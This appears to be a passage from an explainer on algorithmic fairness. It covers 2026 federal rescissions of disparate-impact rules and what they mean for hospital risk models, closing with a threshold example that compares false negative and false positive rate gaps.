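- In June 2026 the Transportation Department announced that it was rescinding part of its civil rights rules, as reported in Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).
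- In July the Education Department decided that a school policy that disproportionately harms one group counts as discrimination only if the discrimination is intentional, according to Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*.
- The Department of Health and Human Services issued a final rule in 2026 that ends its use of disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the subject of KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026).

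The health department's rule matters most for the hospital models in this debate. Title VI bars discrimination by race or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly every hospital. A 2001 Supreme Court ruling stopped private citizens from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, which left federal agencies as the main enforcers.

But an executive order can't repeal a statute. Corbett-Davies and Goel noted in 2018 that disparate-impact law comes largely from federal statutes on areas such as employment and housing, and that Illinois and California have broader laws. A state agency may therefore still have to justify a disparity that federal officials would now ignore.

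A hospital that finds it misses more relapses among Hispanic patients now faces less federal pressure to act, and it still takes a legal risk if it sets a separate threshold for them. It can avoid that risk by collecting better data on the patients it misses, or by lowering the threshold for everyone. If the agency in Example 2 lowered both groups' thresholds from 1 to 0, the FNR gap would shrink from 34 points to 14 and the FPRs would stay equal, but the agency would flag half the people without the outcome in each group.
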